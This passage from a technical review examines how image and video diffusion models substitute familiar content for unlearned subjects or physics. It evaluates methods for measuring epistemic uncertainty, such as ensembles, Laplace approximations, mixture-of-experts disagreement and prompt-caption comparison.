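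The 1,400 tests are the best evidence that substitution can be stable. Unless every test used the same starting noise, the lack of exceptions means the seed did not affect which shape appeared. The order of attributes is less certain to carry over to other models. It comes from tests on plain shapes with widely separated values, such as speeds of 1 and 4, and could change if the colours were two similar reds.

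The models also didn't copy whole clips. One was trained on clips where either a blue square or a red ball moved while the other stayed still, and it correctly generated both moving at once.

### Later tests of extrapolation

In *Learning How the World Evolves*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained the standard diffusion model on Kang and colleagues' simulator and again found a large error outside the trained range. The training clips had speeds of 1 to 4, while the tests included speeds as low as 0.05 and as high as 6, and a wider range of ball sizes. Averaged over five kinds of motion, the error in the ball's position rose from 0.069 inside the range to 0.369 outside it. When a single model was trained on all five motions, the error rose from 0.086 to 0.592.

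Their alternative model reduces each frame to the positions and extents of its visual features. If s₀, s₁ and s₂ are these values in the three opening frames, the model calculates

velocity = s₂ − s₁

acceleration = (s₂ − s₁) − (s₁ − s₀)

A small network predicts only how the acceleration changes, and fixed arithmetic then gives the next position. For a ball at positions 0, 6 and 12, the velocity is 6 and the acceleration is 0. If the network predicts no change, the next position is 18, whatever speeds the training clips contained. The model's position error rose only from 0.044 inside the training range to 0.057 outside it. When Li and colleagues removed the fixed arithmetic and let the network predict each movement directly, the gap between the two errors grew from 0.013 to 0.168.

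Both models trained on the same clips, so the standard model's errors outside the range are partly a result of its design. A gap in the data doesn't by itself determine what a model will do there. However, the demonstration covers only simple simulated scenes, and built-in physics has helped less on real footage. *LaWM* (2026) presents a model with built-in physics and tests it on pendulum lengths, launch speeds and other quantities outside the trained range. When its competitors received the same object tracking, it was the most accurate on four of five tests, but only by 0.004 to 0.006.

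The best evidence against a simple "nearest case" rule in generators trained on general video comes from Khanbayov and Kurban's *PhysWeep* (2026). They gave three open models a picture of an object and a prompt describing, for example, gravity on the Moon or Jupiter, then tracked the object in the generated clip to calculate the gravity its motion implied. If the models fell back on a single default, such as Earth's gravity, or stopped at the nearest common value, a curve through the results should show it. Neither pattern fitted any of the eight combinations of model and physical quantity that had enough usable clips.

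In one of the models, CogVideoX, gravity instead depended on the seed. One seed gave about 11.4 m/s² for every requested value between 5 and 15, and another gave about 7.1. The two average 9.25, fairly close to Earth's 9.8, although neither seed produced that value. The outputs of a model like this very consistently fail to follow the request, but they still differ between seeds, so seed spread would reveal a problem.

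By contrast, bouncing balls in every usable clip from CogVideoX kept 97% to 100% of their speed at each bounce, however bouncy the prompt said they were. DynamiCrafter, another of the three models, did almost the same. For gravity, Khanbayov and Kurban also gave DynamiCrafter a second frame showing how far the object should have fallen, but in every usable clip the object hardly fell. In these cases, different seeds would give similar wrong results. The same models can therefore fail in both ways, depending on the physical quantity and how the user specifies it.

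These results are limited because ten of the 18 combinations of model and quantity gave no usable clips, and two of the models have newer versions. Most of the tests also described the physics in words, so the models may have failed to connect the words with motion. Kang and colleagues' models instead received opening frames that showed the motion.

Newer models still make basic physical errors. *CRONOS* (2026) found that none of the open models it tested, including Wan2.2 and Cosmos3-Super, reliably generated short clips of simple events such as an object falling. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models did worse when a scene involved several physical laws in succession, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. Neither result shows whether the wrong clips resemble familiar cases.

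### Accidents continued as routine

Peddi and colleagues looked for substitution in footage of real events. Of their 1,487 clips, 1,373 come from OOPS, a collection of videos of people's mishaps, and 114 show cooking mistakes. Annotators marked the moment when each accident becomes unavoidable, and the models received only the frames before it. Two annotators who marked the same 100 clips differed by 0.03 seconds on average.

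Human reviewers compared the generated continuations for a subset of 510 clips with what really happened. Each model ran once with a neutral prompt and once with an alert. A vision-language model watched the same opening and wrote the alert, which warned that something was about to go wrong and described the probable consequence. The table gives the share of continuations that showed the same event as the real clip, excluding those the reviewers could not decide. The last column compares only continuations of the same openings, so it differs from the gap between the first two columns.

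| Model | Neutral prompt | With alert | Gain on the same openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0% | 62.2% | 47.1 points |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0% | 16.2% | 11.8 points |
| PixVerse | 8.3% | 9.3% | 5.1 points |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% | 19.4% | 10.0 points |

Peddi and colleagues conclude that training pulls unguided models towards calm, routine motion. In one of their examples, a person's ordinary movements beside a table continue under the neutral prompt, while the alert leads to the backward fall. But the percentages measure how often a continuation matched the real event, and a clip in which the person fell in some other way would also fail to match. They therefore don't show how many of the non-matching continuations were routine. Some failures may also occur because the model receives so little video. Cosmos3-Super bases its continuation on about the last 0.2 seconds before the cut,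 when a stumble may look much like a step.

The test on the full set of clips covered only the two models with public weights and used an automated judge. The alert raised the share of matching events from 4.7% to 7.1% for Wan-VACE and from 3.0% to 6.3% for Cosmos3-Super. The direction of the change is more reliable than the percentages, because the judge agreed poorly with human reviewers. It rated Wan-2.7 with the alert at 13.2%, while the reviewers rated it at 62.2%.

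Accidents like these are unusual, but the training data may still include them. Wan-2.7 produced the right event in most of the clips after one alert, which suggests that it had learned a good deal about these accidents. Without the alert, the model may have generated what most often follows such an opening. Peddi and colleagues kept the seed fixed across prompts, so their figures don't show whether other seeds would have produced the same continuation.

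### Common objects and rare attributes

Ni, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a similar account for still images in *RADIANCE*. They study prompts such as "a thorny dolphin", where the training data contain both parts but hardly ever together. They argue that the usual look of the common object suppresses the rare attribute during denoising, an effect they call "prior dominance". The model may then draw an ordinary smooth dolphin, even if it can draw thorns well on other things.

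An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce a stable error. Suppose smooth dolphins are 10,000 times as common as thorny ones in the training data, and the word "thorny" multiplies the odds of a thorny dolphin by 50. Those odds are then 1 to 200, so about one seed in 200 gives the right picture, and the entropy over the two outcomes is only 0.045 bits. In a model trained on many captioned pictures of thorny dolphins, the word would raise the odds much more.

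Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, base a correction on a similar explanation, which they call "default completion bias". Alongside the requested prompt, they run a version without its rare element, which for the thorny dolphin might be "a dolphin". The difference between the two denoising paths shows the direction in which the model drifts towards the common version, and they remove the part of the guidance that points that way. This made the pictures match rare prompts better without retraining, so at least some of the errors can be fixed without new training data.

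Substitution is only one of the failures in Ni and colleagues' examples. A prompt for a butterfly-shaped bowl can produce a normal bowl with a separate butterfly. The rare attribute can also displace the common object, as when the thorny dolphin becomes a spiky creature that no longer looks like a dolphin. Their correction therefore has to work in both directions. At each step it compares the emerging picture with a reference image of the object and one of the attribute, then strengthens whichever is fading and weakens the other. For "a banana shaped bottle", the picture improved when they suppressed the banana shape. If different seeds lead to different failures, the outputs for a rare combination could vary a lot.

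### Physical information in the network

A wrong output doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested whether video models process physically possible and impossible clips differently. They used two collections of paired clips, IntPhys and InfLevel. In each pair, one clip breaks a basic rule, for example because an object vanishes.

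A diffusion model normally has internal states only for the clips it generates. To obtain them for existing clips, Esmati and colleagues ran the sampler backwards in 100 steps, from the clean clip to noise, and recorded the activity in every block of the denoising network. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of that activity, to tell possible clips from impossible ones. They trained the probes on 60% of the clips and tested them on the other 40%.

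Averaged over the two collections, the probes were right 81.27% of the time for the smallest Wan model and 71.36% for V-JEPA 2, a network designed to learn representations of video by prediction. When the probes received only the compressed clip that enters the denoiser, they were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The information about plausibility must therefore arise inside the denoiser.

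Esmati and colleagues also used Kang and colleagues' clips of falling balls. A linear fit on the activity of three video models recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and explained 88% to more than 99% of the variation in its starting speed. Because the ball's position and speed are visible in the clip, this shows that the networks encode them, but not that they apply the law of gravity.

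The probing results make it harder to conclude from an implausible clip that a model hasn't learned the physics, but they don't establish that it has learned the physics and fails to use it. Recognising an error in a finished clip may be easier than generating a correct one. When Esmati and colleagues disrupted individual blocks during generation, the blocks that affected plausibility most were not those where the probes worked best. In Wan, disrupting the early blocks had the most effect, while the probes worked best much later in the network. Esmati and colleagues describe their results as correlational and note that a successful probe doesn't imply an explicit representation of physical laws. The models they probed had also been trained on general video, whereas Kang and colleagues' models were trained only on video from the simulator.

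Gravity on Earth is a more practical test, because footage of falling objects is common. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, found that objects in most models' clips fall about as slowly as they would on the Moon or Mars. This is some evidence against the substitution view, since Earth should be the most familiar case. Fine-tuning a five-billion-parameter version of Wan on 100 examples corrected most of the problem. So few examples probably changed how the model used what it had already learned, rather than teaching it gravity from nothing. Under the usual definition, the error still counts as epistemic because suitable data reduced it, even if the network already contained the information.

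## The view that only disagreement between models measures missing knowledge

Images generated from different random seeds can vary because the model lacks knowledge or because a prompt has many correct outputs. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, therefore ask how much the output would change if training had produced different parameters that fit the data about as well. If the data show clearly what a lion looks like, all such models should draw lions when prompted for one. If the data contain no lions, one model might draw a cat and another a dog, and the data would favour neither.

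### Measuring disagreement in bits

Bayesian statistics makes "fit the data about as well" precise. It starts with a prior, which is a distribution over possible parameter settings θ, and multiplies the probability of each setting by how well that setting explains the training data D:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

The result is the posterior. Each setting θ is a complete model, and for a prompt x it predicts a distribution p(y | x, θ) over outputs y. Averaging these predictions, weighted by the posterior, gives a combined prediction p̄(y | x). The entropy of p̄ is the total uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which model is right. If that person found out, only the right model's own entropy would remain. The difference is what the person lacked:

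epistemic uncertainty = H(p̄) − average over θ of H(p(y | x, θ))

This quantity is the mutual information between the output and the model, which has the definition

I(y; θ | x) = Σ_θ p(θ | D) Σ_y p(y | x, θ) log₂ [p(y | x, θ) / p̄(y | x)]

The logarithm of the ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so the sum splits in two. The terms with log₂ p(y | x, θ) add up to minus the average entropy. In the terms with log₂ p̄(y | x), summing over θ first turns the weights into p̄(y | x), so these terms add up to H(p̄). Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, credit this definition of epistemic uncertainty to a 2011 paper by Houlsby and colleagues.

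With two equally plausible models and two animals, the formula gives:

| What the two models draw | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always a cat, the other always a dog | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Both a cat half the time and a dog half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| One a cat 80% of the time, the other a dog 80% of the time | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
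| Both always a cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one model always generates one animal and a second model always generates another, there is no seed spread, but epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be. Seed spread is largest when both models split their outputs evenly between the two animals, and epistemic uncertainty is then zero. That even split may well be correct, for example if the prompt was "a pet". Mei and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty as the average entropy of one model's clips once the prompt is specific, which on this view is the part to subtract.

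Checking how often two models' outputs differ isn't enough either, because the evenly split models would draw different animals half the time if each started from its own noise. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) makes this point about classifiers, where the rate of disagreement captures total uncertainty, not just the epistemic part. Methods for diffusion models therefore usually start every model from the same noise. The ideal denoiser depends only on the data distribution, so two models that had learned the same distribution perfectly would turn the same noise into the same picture.

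Some methods use variance in place of entropy:

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

The last term is the epistemic one. It measures only how much the models' means differ, so it can be zero when the mutual information is not. If one model always gives a pixel a brightness of 0.5 and another gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, their means agree and the epistemic variance is zero, but the mutual information is 1 bit. This problem doesn't arise within a single DDPM step, because every model adds the same amount of fresh noise and the models can differ only in their means.

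### Small ensembles

The obvious way to get several plausible models is to train an ensemble of them. Training just one diffusion model on ImageNet takes about 35 GPU-days, so Berry, Brando and Meger looked for a method that needed less compute. Their method, DECU, was the first they knew of to estimate epistemic uncertainty for image diffusion models that take a class label.

DECU keeps the denoiser, encoder and decoder of an existing model fixed. Each of the five ensemble members learns only its own label embedding, the part that turns a class such as "bullfrog" into numbers for the denoiser. This cuts the trainable parameters from 456 million to 512,000, though training each member still took seven days on one GPU.

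To score a class, one randomly chosen member runs the sampler almost to the end. All five members then predict the next step from the same canvas. If dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the predictions of members i and j, the estimate is

Î = −(1/5) Σᵢ ln [(1/5) Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ)]

It is zero if the members agree exactly, and ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats if all five are far apart. With only two members, a squared distance of 1 would give 0.38 nats, and the maximum would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, as in the example with two animals.

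The formula is only a proxy for the mutual information. The sampler in these tests was deterministic, so any two predictions that differ have no overlap. The exact mutual information would therefore be ln 5 whenever all five predictions differ. The estimate instead varies smoothly because of the exponential in the formula, and its size depends on the scale of the compressed image.

Berry and colleagues tested DECU by limiting the training data for some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They gave each member one image for each of 100 classes, 10 for each of another 100, 100 for each of a third 100, and all 1,300 for each of the remaining 700. Averaged over eight noise samples per class, the uncertainty estimates were lower for classes with more images. When the members ran separately from the first step, the average similarity of their finished pictures, on a scale where 1 means identical, was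 almost the same for classes with one image (0.36) and 10 images (0.37), but rose to 0.41 with 100 and 0.51 with 1,300.

This is a proper test with known gaps in the training data, but its design favours disagreement. Each ensemble member received its own random selection of images for the rare classes, while all members received the same images for the full classes. Two members trained on different single photographs of a cleaver could disagree because the photographs differ, not only because they had little data. If a commercial model's training set had only one photograph of some object, every member of an ensemble trained on that set would receive the same photograph.

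DECU also leaves out uncertainty in about 99.9% of the network. The fixed denoiser apparently came from a model trained on all of ImageNet, so it could probably already draw cleavers, and the members lacked the link from the label to the picture. The timing of the comparison is another limit. Berry and colleagues measured disagreement only five steps before the end of a 1,000-step process, because members that run separately for longer drift apart until the estimate approaches its maximum. With five steps left, one member has already determined the subject and layout, and the others differ only in how they finish the picture.

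### Approximate posteriors around one trained model

The Laplace approximation avoids training an ensemble. It treats the posterior as a bell curve centred on the trained model's parameters and sets its width from the curvature of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply when a parameter changes, the data determine that parameter well and the bell curve is narrow. For a single parameter, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. Sampling from the bell curve gives slightly altered copies of the model.

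Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, used disagreement between models to find bad pictures among a model's outputs. They drew five altered copies of the model and ran each from the same noise as the original picture. They then embedded the results with CLIP, fitted a Gaussian to the embeddings and computed its entropy, which they call the picture's generative uncertainty. Unlike DECU, which scores a class, this method scores an individual starting noise.

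Jazbec and colleagues mention earlier Bayesian work on two older kinds of generator, a Bayesian generative adversarial network from 2017 and a Bayesian variational autoencoder from 2019. In 2024, Chan and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, a network that produces parameters for another network, for diffusion models and applied it to tasks such as sharpening low-resolution images. BayesDiff, also from 2024, used the Laplace approximation but added up uncertainty over pixels at every sampling step. Jazbec and colleagues found that it mostly picked out cluttered backgrounds, as did their own score when they computed it on pixels instead of embeddings.

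They compared the methods by generating 12,000 pictures with models trained on ImageNet and discarding the 2,000 with the worst scores. The table gives results for two models, ADM and UViT. FID measures how far the features of the generated pictures are from those of real ones, and lower is better. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones.

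| Basis for keeping 10,000 pictures | FID, ADM | FID, UViT | Precision, UViT | Recall, UViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.31 | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Realism score | 9.76 | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% |

The method can work with fairly little compute. With one altered copy instead of five, and half the usual sampling steps for that copy, the FID for ADM was 10.36, still well below the FID for random choice.

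These results show that the uncertainty score finds malformed pictures, which is a different task from finding missing knowledge. The realism score, which measures how close a picture is to a set of real ones and involves no uncertainty about the model, did about as well. The pictures with the lowest generative uncertainty mostly looked like standard examples of their class, so an ordinary dolphin drawn for "a thorny dolphin" might well pass the filter. The uncertainty score does seem to add some information, though, since it correlated only weakly with realism and combining the two scores lowered the FID for UViT to 7.60.

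Jazbec and colleagues applied the approximation only to the last layer of the denoiser, which in ADM has about 14,000 of the 421 million parameters, and they ignored correlations between those parameters. The approximation is also a bell curve around one solution, so it can't represent a very different solution that fits the data equally well. For example, one training run might produce a model that draws cats for the lion prompt, and another run a model that draws dogs. Small changes to the first model may never reveal the second.

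### Sampling parameters from the whole network

Gupta and colleagues address the restriction to the last layer. Their method, FLARE, picks parameters at random from all layers and calculates how uncertainty in them affects the picture. At each step it needs J, a table of how strongly each output value responds to each parameter, and Σ_θ, the variances and covariances of the parameters under the Laplace approximation. The curvature comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the training data determine the parameters. One denoising step then adds

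b² J Σ_θ Jᵀ

to the uncertainty of the canvas, where b is a constant set by the noise schedule. With one parameter and one output, if the output moves by 3 for each unit of the parameter and the parameter's variance is 0.01, the added variance is b² × 9 × 0.01 = 0.09b². FLARE multiplies the uncertainty already in the canvas by another constant, a², adds the new term and repeats this until the picture is finished. The sampler's own random noise never enters the total.

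The researchers tested FLARE on synthetic time series: two kinds of sine wave, waves of changing frequency, and waves that die away. They trained a classifier to tell generated series from real ones, then measured how much of its advantage over guessing disappeared when they kept only the series with the lowest uncertainty. They kept half of the series in most tests and a quarter for the waves of changing frequency.

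| Method | Sine waves | Changing frequency | Dying away |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 13% | 42% | 10% |
| Laplace, last layer only | 47% | 59% | −19% |
| FLARE | 93% | 74% | 85% |

The negative figure means that filtering made the generated series easier to recognise. For FLARE on the decaying waves, Gupta and colleagues report 76% in their text but 85% in their table. FLARE is clearly ahead either way, and the comparison is good evidence that the last layer alone misses a lot.

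Gupta and colleagues didn't test FLARE on images, and there are reasons to expect difficulties there. The calculation has no term for how the denoiser responds to a changed canvas. If a small early shift tips a picture from a cat towards a dog, later steps will enlarge the difference, but FLARE only multiplies the shift by a fixed constant. It also ignores correlations between the uncertainty already in the canvas and what each step adds, though Gupta and colleagues found these negligible in a numerical check.

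The theorem that a random subset of parameters is accurate enough is also hard to apply to large image models. The subset must have at least as many parameters as there are values in the training data used to compute the curvature. ImageNet at the compression DECU used contains about 16 billion values, while DECU's model has 456 million parameters. One could compute the curvature from a small part of the data, but the subset would still have to be very large. FLARE may still work well on images, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

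### Experts inside an existing model

Some image generators already contain several networks that could disagree. A mixture-of-experts model has parallel versions of some layers, called experts, and a router that sets how much each one contributes for a given prompt. In *EMoE*, Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025) measure how much the experts differ. They estimate that training an equivalent ensemble from scratch would take 150,000 GPU-hours per expert, at a cost of about $600,000.

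EMoE separates the experts at the first layer where the prompt enters the denoiser. With four experts, this creates four paths through the network, all starting from the same noise. Halfway through the denoiser, during the first denoising step, each path produces 81,920 numbers. EMoE takes the variance of each number across the four paths and averages these variances to get the score. A user can therefore get the score before the picture is generated. Generating one picture took 4.5 seconds with the score and 3.6 seconds without it.

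On 40,000 English captions, prompts with lower uncertainty led to pictures that matched them slightly better. The average CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt, was 31.58 for the quarter of prompts with the lowest uncertainty and 31.22 for the quarter with the highest. The trend is statistically very clear, but a difference of about 1% is too small to help much in deciding whether to trust a particular English prompt.

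The difference between languages was much larger. Berry and colleagues translated 10,000 of the captions into Finnish, a language they expected to be rare in the training data. The pictures' average CLIP score, measured against the original English captions, fell from 31.39 to 16.41, and the average uncertainty rose from 0.37 to 0.48. EMoE distinguished Finnish prompts from English ones with an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.571 for DECU. Across 25 languages, average uncertainty and average CLIP score had a correlation of −0.79.

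The AUROC matters because the score was computed without any information about languages. It isn't impressive as a practical result, since a simple language detector would separate Finnish from English almost perfectly. The word "pizza", which is the same in both languages, is a more specific test. Of the Finnish prompts containing it, 47% fell in the quarter with the lowest uncertainty, compared with 22% of the English ones. The score therefore appears to depend on whether the model recognises something in the prompt, and not only on the prompt's language.

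The four experts came from public versions of Stable Diffusion that other developers had adapted: one for realistic photographs, one for anime and two for fantasy or dreamlike art. They aren't draws from a posterior, which contains models that could each be right about the same data. The anime and photographic models learned from different pictures to do different jobs, so they can disagree about how to draw a girl's face even though both were trained on thousands of faces. Berry and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the Bayesian argument only as motivation for their measure.

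*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found the same problem in language models. When the models had different specialities, disagreement was high even on questions that one of them answered correctly, because the others gave different, wrong answers. Disagreement was a better measure of uncertainty when the models had similar knowledge and each question had a single answer.

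EMoE's score can still be useful when the experts were built for different purposes. If the anime expert differed from the others by the same amount on every prompt, the ranking of prompts wouldn't change. Berry and colleagues also repeated the English test with Stable Diffusion versions 1.2 to 1.5 as the experts, and the score remained informative, which makes it less likely that the score mainly reflects style. But these experts are even less independent, because each was fine-tuned from similar weights on similar data.

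EMoE also captures less than disagreement between four separate models would. Its paths share a text encoder, and in later layers each path combines the experts in the usual way. The paths differ only in which expert they use in one early layer. If the text encoder mapped a Finnish word to the wrong concept, every path would start from the same mistake.

None of the main experiments for these four methods compared the method's score with simple seed spread on a known gap in the training data. The theoretical argument that disagreement is the better measure of missing knowledge is strong, but its main empirical claim remains largely untested for image generators. In the language-model tests by Vashurin and colleagues, disagreement between models was the worse detector of wrong answers.

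### When every model has the same gap

The main objection to this view is that models that share a gap in their data can fill it in the same way, and then comparing them reveals no more than comparing seeds. In the last row of the table with two animals, both models always draw a cat, so epistemic uncertainty is zero whether the prompt asked for a cat or a lion. Kang and colleagues' simulator model turned a blue ball into a square in all 1,400 tests. If separately trained copies did the same, their disagreement would be zero even though they made the error every time.

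Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, observed something similar in a world model for robots. The model predicts the embedding of the next frame, not its pixels, as a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors and compared 200 pairs of runs that were identical until the simulated world changed partway through one of them. When the floor became slippery and the block kept sliding after a push, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual value, while disagreement between the predictors fell to 0.77 times. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on how the block moves, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual value.

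Under familiar conditions, the disagreement was informative, with a rank correlation with the position error of 0.56 one step ahead, falling to 0.22 by 15 steps. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for five separately trained world models. Their disagreement correlated with the prediction error at 0.68 when the actions resembled those in the training data, but at 0.03 when the actions were random.

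To find out why the predictors missed the slippery floor, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames that each predictor receives with copies of the current one. This removed all evidence that the block was moving but changed the error on the slippery floor by less than 3%, so the predictors had hardly been using that evidence. On the normal training floor, the block moves only while the robot pushes it, so the current frame and the action are nearly enough to predict the next frame. All three predictors could therefore do well in training without learning to use evidence that a block is sliding.

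This experiment covers one task, and its three predictors received only about 5% of the published model's training. The published model also ignored the block's motion, so undertraining doesn't explain that part of the result. The experiment also involves a change in the simulated world's rules, while a missing animal is a gap in content. In both cases, the question is whether the models have any reason to differ.

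*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that training can remove disagreement between models even when much is unknown. In the simplest version of the argument, a hidden fact is equally likely to be A or B, and the training data contain no information about which. A correct posterior gives equal weight to a model certain of A and a model certain of B, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. But a network trained on many problems of this kind does best by answering "50% A, 50% B" every time. With enough training, every member of an ensemble converges on that answer, and the disagreement between them falls to zero.

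In a slightly noisier version, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, but the estimate from ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. If the same happened with the lion prompt, each model would draw cats half the time and dogs the other half. The problem would then show up as variation between seeds but not as disagreement between the models.

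Young's proof of this collapse assumes that the training objective has one best answer and that all ensemble members reach it. When many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, the members do differ, but Young shows that in linear models how much they differ depends on the random starting weights. Doubling the spread of those weights quadruples the variance between members, with no change in the data.

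### Whether better ensembles would solve this

Young also gives the best reply for the Bayesian view. If an ensemble's members were true draws from the posterior, some would be certain of A and others certain of B, and their disagreement would give the right amount of uncertainty. The objection therefore applies to the usual ways of building ensembles, not to mutual information as a definition of epistemic uncertainty. Young cites earlier work in which ensemble members do become posterior samples if their starting weights are drawn from the prior and training keeps each member tied to its starting weights.

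Making ensemble members more independent helps. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a robot world model whose ensemble members share most of one network, as DECU's do. Training the members separately made the uncertainty estimates about twice as good at 100 steps ahead. The estimates were still too small by a factor of 5.2, and ranges that should have contained the true value 68% of the time did so only 15%. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that, in networks for graph-structured data, even separately trained members computed nearly the same function, including on shifted data where their errors grew.

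The Bayesian reply also depends on the prior. A posterior can only spread its weight over models that the prior allows, and if none of them is right, more data can concentrate it on a wrong one. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) shows this with an ensemble and with a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model. With a large training set, both made incorrect predictions with high confidence. For image generators, hardly anyone can say what prior over pictures a given network and training procedure imply, so it is difficult to know whether that prior gives "a lion" any meaningful probability.

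Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble would have detected their slippery floor. Different starting weights change how predictors extrapolate from the information they use, but these predictors didn't use the block's motion at all. Khan and Šiljak suggest building predictors that infer properties such as friction from recent frames. They also suggest checking that the model's inputs contain the relevant information, and that the model uses it, before trusting any uncertainty estimate.

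None of the papers on the four generator methods directly answers the objection. The EMoE paper comes closest, warning that disagreement is uninformative if the experts behave nearly identically. How serious this problem is for image generators depends on what determines the image a model substitutes for a subject it hasn't learned. If the shared training data and network design lead models to replace a lion with a cat, every member of the ensemble will draw a cat. If random differences in training determine whether a model draws a cat or a dog, the members will differ, and the ensemble will detect a gap in knowledge that sampling a single model with different seeds could miss.

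## The view that error should be estimated directly

Some researchers estimate how wrong an output is by checking it against something outside the model, such as the prompt, instead of inferring error from variety or disagreement. They do this because comparing the members of an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that they all share. An outside check can detect errors that repeat on every seed as well as errors that vary.

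Error and missing knowledge are different. Even a perfect video model that shows a die landing on three is wrong if the real die lands on five. The PUNC method compares generated images with their prompts and tries to infer missing knowledge from the mismatches. C3, a method for robot video, estimates only how likely each part of a frame is to be accurate.

### Checking a picture against its prompt

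Franchi and colleagues developed PUNC (Prompt-based UNCertainty estimation). It generates one picture, has a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) caption it, and compares the caption with the prompt. This takes much less computation than some alternatives, including one of their baselines, which needs about 50 times as many passes through the image model as a single generation.

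To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, they treat the prompt and the picture as sets of concepts:

recall = concepts in both / concepts in the prompt

precision = concepts in both / concepts in the picture

Low recall means requested things are missing from the picture, which Franchi and colleagues interpret as epistemic uncertainty. Low precision means the picture contains a lot that nobody asked for, which they interpret as aleatoric uncertainty because a vague prompt leaves the model to fill in the rest.

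Suppose the prompt is "a thorny dolphin leaping from the sea" and the caption is "a smooth grey dolphin leaping from the blue sea at sunset". The prompt has four concepts (thorny, dolphin, leaping, sea) and the caption has seven. They share three, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75 and precision is 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

PUNC uses standard scores for comparing texts because software can't count concepts directly. ROUGE-1 counts matching words. Six of the prompt's seven words appear in the caption, which gives a recall of 0.86. The caption has eleven words, so the precision is 0.55. ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest series that appears in both texts in the same order, and it gives the same result here.

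Now suppose a second picture shows the thorny dolphin correctly, and the captioner writes "a dolphin covered in spikes jumps out of the ocean". Only "a", "dolphin" and "the" match, so recall falls to 3/7 ≈ 0.43, and PUNC would rate the correct picture as the more uncertain one. BERTScore reduces this problem by comparing embeddings of words:

recall = (1/|R|) Σ_{r∈R} max_{c∈C} cos(r, c)

R is the set of words or word pieces in the prompt, and C is the set in the caption. The formula finds the closest match in C for each r in R and averages the similarities, so a pair like "thorny" and "spikes" still raises the score. Precision is the same average taken over the caption's words, each matched to the closest word in the prompt.

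### Scores on unfamiliar subjects

For familiar prompts, Franchi and colleagues used 20,000 detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs, written by GPT-4. Their OOD prompts describe satellite images (20,000), microscope images (10,000) and textures (5,000). They count these subjects as OOD because they consider such images rare in LAION-5B, a public collection used to train many image models. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, PixArt-Σ and SDXS, which generates a picture in a single step. The captioner was Molmo, a vision-language model.

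The comparison uses three adapted baselines. DDPM-OOD adds noise to a generated picture and measures how well the model restores it. LMD hides parts of the picture and has the model fill them in. The third compares two pictures generated from the same prompt. The table gives the AUROC for telling OOD prompts from familiar ones, averaged over the image models. The averages for DDPM-OOD and LMD exclude SDXS. Each baseline column shows that baseline's best variant.

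| OOD prompts | PUNC, ROUGE-L recall | PUNC, BERTScore recall | DDPM-OOD or LMD | Two pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Satellite | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Texture | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

PUNC was clearly best on microscope prompts, slightly ahead on satellite prompts and well behind on textures. Franchi and colleagues suggest that the image models' training data may have included textures, which would make those prompts more familiar than intended.

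Comparing two pictures did worse than guessing on the microscope and satellite prompts. The result depends partly on the similarity measure. For PixArt-Σ on microscope prompts, Franchi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.35 from pixel differences and 0.63 from CLIP embeddings. Using seven pictures instead of two didn't help the pixel version, which scored 0.33.

The main problem with this test is that different models wrote the two groups of prompts. GPT-4 described the familiar images, while LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, described the OOD ones. One satellite prompt includes the comment that the image is highly pixelated and lacks features for a detailed analysis. A caption of an excellent satellite picture would not include that comment, so recall would be low even for a model that had learned satellite images well.

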